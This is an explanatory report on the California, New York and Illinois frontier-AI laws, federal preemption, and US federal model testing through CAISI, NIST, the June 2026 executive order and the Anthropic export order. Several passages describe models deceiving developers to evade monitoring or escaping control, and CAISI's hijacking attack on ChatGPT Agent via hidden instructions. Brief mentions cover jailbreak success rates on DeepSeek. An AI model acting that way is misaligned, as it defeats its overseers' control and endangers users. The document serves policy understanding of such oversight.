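# State frontier-AI laws and federal testing standards in the United States: preemption and duplication

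## How state and federal authority over AI models fit together

Both the states and the federal government can regulate companies that build AI models, but the states have acted first on the largest models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress has passed no comparable law, though some members want a national one that would replace the state laws. Federal officials test many of the same models, mostly under voluntary arrangements with the companies.

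State and federal regulation of AI models raises three questions. Where do the requirements overlap? Which state requirements does federal law override now, and which would it override under the bills before Congress? When state and federal governments require the same thing of a company, does the duplication make anyone safer or only add cost and confusion? Answering these questions requires a few terms from computing and more from constitutional law.

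### What a frontier model is

An AI model of the kind at issue here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly runs the model on a huge body of text, images or other data, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

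Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so protection against theft is a common requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry approaches published by the Washington think tank CSIS, found security measures in nearly all of them.

The state laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of California's law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted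 to many different tasks. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about four months.

Training compute is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is. A developer can calculate it before training starts, which nobody can do for a model's ability to help design a weapon. But training methods improve, so a future model below the compute threshold may match a current one above it. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks later, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definition.

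Testing a model for dangerous capabilities means finding out how it could help someone who wanted to cause serious harm, or what it could do if it acted without supervision. Testers write tasks that approximate these situations, such as laboratory problems that normally take a trained virologist to solve, or a replica of a company's network for the model to try to break into. They try to get the model's best performance, often with the safety filters off, and compare the result with a threshold chosen in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer is supposed to add protections or withhold the model.

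Such a test measures what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to misuse it. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the testers may have failed to elicit the ability. Still, a striking result can influence policy quickly. Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a restricted release in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, that led the White House to briefly consider a government review of the most capable models before release.

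### How a state can regulate a company based elsewhere

States have a general power, called the police power, to govern for the sake of public health, safety and welfare. Congress can act only under the powers that the Constitution lists, and the important one here is the power to regulate commerce among the states.

Illinois can regulate a company in San Francisco because that company does business in Illinois. In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against out-of-state producers who challenged a California law. The law banned the sale within the state of certain pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Justice Gorsuch wrote that companies that choose to sell in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various states".

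The producers had relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars a state from discriminating against businesses from other states, even where Congress has not acted. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to adopt the much broader limit the producers wanted, which would have almost automatically invalidated a state law if its practical effect was to control commerce outside the state.

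The AI laws depend on the same kind of connection to the state. New York's applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same wording for the duty to file a disclosure statement. Offering a chatbot to people in Chicago would presumably be enough of a connection. California's definitions contain no such phrase, but this matters less because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

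A pork producer can raise some pigs in bigger stalls and send only those to California, but an AI developer is not going to train one frontier model for New York and another for Ohio. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet rules should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state a user is in. A developer could use location to withdraw a model from one state, but it could not so easily confine a rule about risk assessment to that state's users, because the assessment concerns the model itself. Even so, Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a briefing for a Vermont House committee, thought the dormant Commerce Clause would probably not stop states from enforcing AI laws, since these laws do not seem to discriminate on purpose against outsiders.

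### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces a state's power. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it regardless of their own state's law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for Congress, describes four kinds of preemption. In all of them, the central issue is what Congress intended.

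In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a particular thing. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", so a state cannot cap air fares.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left no room for state rules, even though it did not explicitly bar them. Locomotive equipment is one such field, so a state cannot add its own rule there even if that rule is consistent with the federal one.

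Impossibility preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. The Supreme Court gave a hypothetical example in which federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8%, so no avocado could be sold legally in that state.

Obstacle preemption applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. Federal regulators once let carmakers choose among several crash-protection devices, partly so that the public would get used to airbags gradually. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that people could not sue Honda under state law for leaving out a driver's airbag. Honda could have installed the airbag without breaking any federal rule, but such lawsuits would have taken away the choice regulators meant to give carmakers.

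A state law is not invalid merely because it resembles a federal requirement. Most Americans who file a state income tax return, for example, repeat much of what they put in the federal one, and the state return is lawful. Duplication means that two authorities require the same act, so someone has to do it or document it twice. A conflict exists when nobody can meet both requirements, or when a state rule defeats a federal purpose. Conflict makes a state law invalid, but duplication does so only if Congress has taken over the field or has expressly barred state rules on the subject.

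Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, also stress that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in an area, because the Supreme Court requires a federal scheme that regulates private actors. But according to Adkins and colleagues, a preemption clause meets this requirement if it is best read as restricting private parties or giving them rights, and the Court has treated the airline statute as giving carriers a right to operate free of state rules on fares. Congress can therefore preempt state law in order to deregulate, though Fu and Phillips-Robins find that it has more often replaced the state rules it removed with a federal rule.

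### Floors and ceilings

When Congress sets a national rule, it has to decide whether the rule is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Federal hazardous-waste law is a floor because it lets states impose more stringent requirements. Federal meat-inspection law is a ceiling on the matters it covers because it bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, even where a slaughterhouse could easily meet both.

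A single federal statute can let states exceed its standards in some areas and restrict them in others. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, holds up the Clean Air Act as a model for AI because it sets a baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. For new cars, however, the federal standard is closer to a ceiling. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that in 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution and allowed only California, which already had its own, to seek a waiver.

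A federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules can still leave them a role. When Congress set national rules for nutrition labels, it let state officials enforce those rules but not change them.

If Congress does not make its choice clear, the courts have to infer it, and the results can be hard to predict. The Court treated the airbag regulation as a ceiling. Eleven years later, it considered another federal car-safety rule, which let manufacturers choose between two types of rear seatbelt. This time it allowed a state-law claim to go ahead, because giving manufacturers that choice had not been an important aim of the regulators.

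### Which federal instruments bind a company

Federal AI policy takes several legal forms that differ greatly in force, though news reports often fail to distinguish them. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest, but the last two switch places in practice if an agreement lets the company withdraw.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Can it bind a private company? | Can it displace state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
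| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it | Yes, within that power | Yes, within that power |
| Executive order | The president | Not by itself; it directs federal agencies | Not directly |
| Agreement with a company | An agency and the company | Only the company that signs, and only as far as the terms are enforceable | Not by itself |
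| Voluntary guidance | A federal agency | No | No |

Executive orders cause the most confusion. In December 2025 President Trump signed one that declared a national policy of minimal AI regulation and criticized state laws as an obstacle to it. The order "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law", according to *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Instead, it directed agencies to pursue lawsuits, guidance and conditions on federal funding. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that the order gave the Justice Department no new legal powers, so a lawsuit against a state needs some other basis in the Constitution or an existing federal law. An agency can displace state law by regulation, as Sehgal noted, but only if Congress has given it the power to regulate the subject.

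Presidents can sometimes bind companies directly when Congress has already given them power over private conduct, as it has with economic sanctions and, broadly, export controls. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models created only a voluntary framework for giving the government access before release. But on 12 June, CSIS reports, the government also issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

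A state can choose to give legal effect to federal contracts and guidance that would not otherwise override its laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, even though a contract would not normally defeat a state statute under the Supremacy Clause. The text does not make clear whether an agreement to let federal officials test a model counts as such a contract. The law also lets a state office accept compliance with certain nonbinding federal guidance on incident reporting as compliance with California's own rules.

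### The sequence of events

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). On 9 January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national law, and on 27 March Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the spring, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the developers that had agreed to pre-release evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. The voluntary federal framework followed in June. On 6 July Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the third state with a frontier law and the first to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's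 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

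## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The three state laws let developers choose how to manage catastrophic risk, and require the largest developers to publish and follow their methods. None of the laws sets a safety test that a model must pass or requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), copies long passages of it, and the Illinois General Assembly reused much of the same text in SB 315. The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, registration, whistleblower protection and audits.

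### Who the laws cover

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26-operation threshold. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big company can count as large.

Every frontier developer has to publish some basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework and summaries of their risk assessments, register in New York and Illinois, and hire an auditor under the Illinois law.

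Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the three laws define identically. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the harm has to come from a single incident in which a frontier model plays a material part. That harm must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
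- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrow enough to exclude a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time, because no single incident would be large enough. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

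New York exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with the Empire AI research consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemption. Both states also preempt local regulation. California's SB 53 displaces local rules adopted in 2025 or later that specifically address how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Some members of Congress would like to preempt state laws in a similar way.

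### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer has to write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics:

- how the developer uses national, international and industry standards;
- the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, and how it assesses them;
- the protections it applies in response;
- how it reviews those assessments and protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
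- its use of outside evaluators;
- when it updates the framework;
- how it secures unreleased model weights;
- how it responds to critical safety incidents;
- how its management makes sure that all this happens;
- how it handles risks from its own internal use of models, including a model getting around oversight.

The laws specify the topics a developer must address but let the developer decide how to address them. They do not name a set of problems or a passing score. For example, one company could decide to withhold any model that helps beginners solve a third of a set of virology problems, and another could set the threshold at two thirds. Both could comply, as long as they published their thresholds and kept to them.

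In California and Illinois, the framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess risks and protections. A company might well satisfy that wording by explaining why it uses none. New York's version is slightly more demanding. The framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each required topic, which might give the state's Attorney General a better case against a vague document.

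Under all three laws, a large developer can now face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but found the information inconsistent and insufficient.

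A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The three texts don't prevent the new version from being weaker. This seems to me the most important limit on the approach, because a company under commercial pressure can relax a threshold instead of failing to meet it, although it has to do so publicly.

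California has required a framework since 1 January 2026. New York's duty begins on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's a year after that.

### Transparency reports and internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer's report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

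Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework. They can put this information in a system card or model card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

Illinois's duty to publish summaries has no delayed start, so it applies from January 2027, but it refers to assessments under a framework that the state does not require until 2028. In practice, large developers will already have a framework for California.

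Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The laws require a transparency report only when a developer releases a model to outsiders, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months, to write code or do research, without publishing one. The laws separately require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York and Illinois the state office must agree to the change.

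These summaries are confidential and go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

### Critical safety incidents

All three laws recognize the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
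- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, none of the three laws would require a report of the theft.

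In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois requires the developer to send the report to the Attorney General as well as the emergency agency.

All three states require developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They must disclose it to an appropriate authority, which might be a police force or public safety agency rather than the state office that receives ordinary reports. Developers can amend a report as they learn more, and members of the public can also report incidents. Each law also lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one.

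The public will not see the individual reports because all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. The state offices must send anonymized summaries to the governor and to the legislature or its leaders every year, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the laws requires the offices to publish those summaries.

### Whistleblower protection

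California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Both states also prohibit developers from using contracts to silence these employees. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In Illinois, they can also report to the state's emergency agency.

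Large developers also have to provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. They have to update the employee who made the report on the investigation every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

California gives employees stronger means of enforcement. A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Illinois's SB 315 lacks those procedures, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

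The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It leaves employees with whatever rights they have under other laws.

### Registration, ownership and fees

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering that state's law. California has no such requirement.

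The statement must name the developer, its offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also list anyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so many would have nobody to list. New York requires a renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day.

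Operating without a statement is unlawful, as it would be without a license, but neither law gives officials a safety standard for accepting or rejecting a statement. A developer qualifies by identifying itself and paying, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

New York gave its office broader power than California and Illinois gave their agencies. The office can make rules to implement the act, and it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks directly to the office. New York's requirements could therefore diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature.

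### Illinois's independent audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

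The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The required audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other sections. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls.

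The auditor checks whether the developer kept its own commitments. An auditor can find that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, or released a model that had crossed one of the developer's thresholds. The act does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the threshold was sensible.

Auditors get access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require them to read these on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

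### Penalties and enforcement

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. None of the laws expressly authorizes officials to order a model off the market.

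These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A startup with little revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and be required to report incidents, yet face no civil penalty under these acts for failing to report them.

The state Attorney General brings the cases, but the New York and Illinois offices can impose the daily penalties for registration failures. New York's new office receives incident reports and only has to consider passing them on to the Attorney General. The New York and Illinois laws also state that they give private citizens no right to sue over violations.

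| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
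| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How New York rewrote its law

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 determined coverage mainly by the cost of computing. The threshold was $100 million, or $5 million for a model made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. The act also prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the news site PYMNTS reported.

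Governor Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one based on California's.

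The rewrite gave companies more certainty. A developer can count operations and revenue more easily than it can predict whether a court will find a risk unreasonable, and it can use nearly the same framework and transparency reports in both states. But New York gave up the only provision in any of these laws that would have prohibited releasing a model because it was too dangerous. The state kept the 72-hour deadline and gained the new office, with its registration system and rulemaking power.

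Illinois legislators then followed the same pattern, partly to encourage a national standard, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, which matches CBS News' report that he signed on a Monday, but Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July.

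### Preparations for January 2027

New York's preparations were well under way by December 2026. Its new AI oversight office had its first full-time employee by September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies it covers, so developers must work out for themselves whether they qualify (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The office will publish a list of those that file.

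A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Hochul has also suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. The office's rulemaking power under the current act covers the existing duties and additional reporting or publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably need new legislation.

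California's Office of Emergency Services must deliver its first summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports and the Department of Technology's first review of SB 53's definitions are due by the same date. The law gives the emergency office little room to write its own rules, since the only regulations it mentions for that office are those designating equivalent federal standards.

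Illinois's emergency agency must be ready to receive disclosure statements, incident reports and internal-use summaries when SB 315 takes effect on 1 January. It must also estimate its costs for the year so it can divide them among the large developers.

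## Federal testing standards and their legal force

None of the three state laws provides for state officials to test models. Federal officials test models, but almost always with the developer's consent. By December 2026, the federal government had four voluntary arrangements for frontier models and had used a binding power once, against Anthropic in June. The table ranks all five by their force on developers, strongest first.

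| Instrument | Who runs it | What the developer provides | What is public | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Commerce Department | No test access; it had to cut off foreign users | Not the order itself | Civil and criminal penalties |
| CAISI testing agreements | CAISI | Access to models, often before release | Some results | No penalty |
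| Framework under the June 2026 executive order | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Up to 30 days' early access | The order, but not the framework or the tests | No penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The companies, with a White House task force following progress | No test access | The text and the deadlines | No penalty |
| Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | NIST | Nothing | All of it | No penalty |

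Only the export-control order could bind a company without its consent. A CAISI agreement ranks next in legal force because a company that signs one may have obligations under its terms. The June executive order has no more direct force on developers than guidance does.

### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

CAISI belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which writes technical standards but does not regulate. The Biden administration created CAISI in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, days after issuing an executive order on AI. That order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold the three states now use, and to share their safety test results.

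President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land recounts, but his administration kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and made it the industry's main government contact for testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The tests focus on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

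Developers can give testers much more access than an ordinary user account provides. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given CAISI and its British counterpart several versions of its systems, from fully protected to unprotected, along with internal documentation of its safeguards. By comparing those versions, testers can tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous request because it lacked the ability or because a filter stopped it.

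CAISI used such access to test ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts for its user, and in July 2025 found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI combined these with a hijacking attack, in which instructions hidden in something the agent reads take control of it. The combined attack worked in about half of attempts and would have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

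CAISI has no general duty to publish its findings, so public information about this work is uneven. One of its most detailed reports concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had signed no agreement with CAISI but whose model weights anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested.

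A developer that declines to sign a testing agreement with CAISI faces no legal penalty. CAISI cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or delay a release, even when the model does badly in CAISI's tests. Some bills in Congress would give CAISI or another office binding powers.

### NIST's written guidance

NIST also publishes guidance that any company can follow without signing anything. Four documents bear most directly on frontier models.

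| Document | Version | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Risk Management Framework* | Final, January 2023 | Managing the risks of any AI system |
| *Generative AI Profile* | Final, July 2024 | Applying the framework to models that produce text, images and other content |
| *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* | Second public draft, January 2025 | Keeping people from using powerful models to cause serious harm |
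| *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Choosing, running and reporting tests |

The *AI Risk Management Framework* is the most widely known of the federal standards and the least specific. It recommends that an organization assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and act on them. The *Generative AI Profile* adds more than 200 suggested actions and twelve kinds of risk, including easier access to information about weapons.

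The draft on misuse comes closest to what a state frontier AI framework has to cover. It advises developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, for example by comparing it with existing models. It also advises them to protect the weights from theft and to delay deployment until they have the risk under control.

The benchmark draft addresses the more basic problem that two honest testers can get different results from the same model. A model will probably do better on a hacking task with a hundred attempts than with one, so a score means little unless the tester reports such conditions.

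None of the four sets a passing score. A company can therefore claim to follow NIST guidance while tolerating high risk, and an outsider would have trouble disproving the claim. The White House can also change the guidance without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the *AI Risk Management Framework*.

### The June 2026 executive order and the NSA

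The June order brought the intelligence agencies into model testing. President Trump had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before he signed the final one, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The earlier version would have given the government access to a model 90 days before its release, but the final order allows up to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process to measure how well models can carry out advanced cyber tasks. The NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads the process. Its director consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Coverage under the order thus depends on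 what a model can do, whereas coverage under the state laws depends on the number of operations used to train it.

The other is a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

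Under the order, the 30 days end when the company releases the model to those other trusted partners. News reports commonly describe them as ending at the model's public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, officials could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

The order's testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. NIST has only a consulting role in the new process, but Davis Wright Tremaine expects that assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

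Developers do not have to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The White House also wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," according to PBS. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about how models will be chosen for scrutiny.

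In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized its voluntary AI testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

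Twenty-eight organizations, including groups that rarely agree, such as the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts. But they argued that smaller and open-source developers would be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies knew the process, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules.

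The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to do well on them. But officials could publish who may apply, how long a review takes and how to dispute a finding without revealing the questions.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

Ten days after the president signed the June order, the government showed that it could act without a developer's consent. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newly launched models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

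The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not easily separate its users by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The government did not publish the order. Anthropic described it as an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The main statute in this area, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. It also covers some transfers inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, this can count as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home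 country. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

Applying those rules to a chatbot is legally doubtful because the user only sends questions and gets answers, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009 the Commerce Department itself advised that providing computing capacity over a network is a service outside the export rules. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law because it covered the mere use of a model.

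A senior administration official blamed Anthropic for not taking seriously enough a request to fix problems with the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources told the outlet that officials had warned Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the June order. Officials at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. Without the order's text or a full public account of the problems, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the controls.

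The restrictions ended after 18 days. In a letter dated 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the two models or make them available to foreigners in the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

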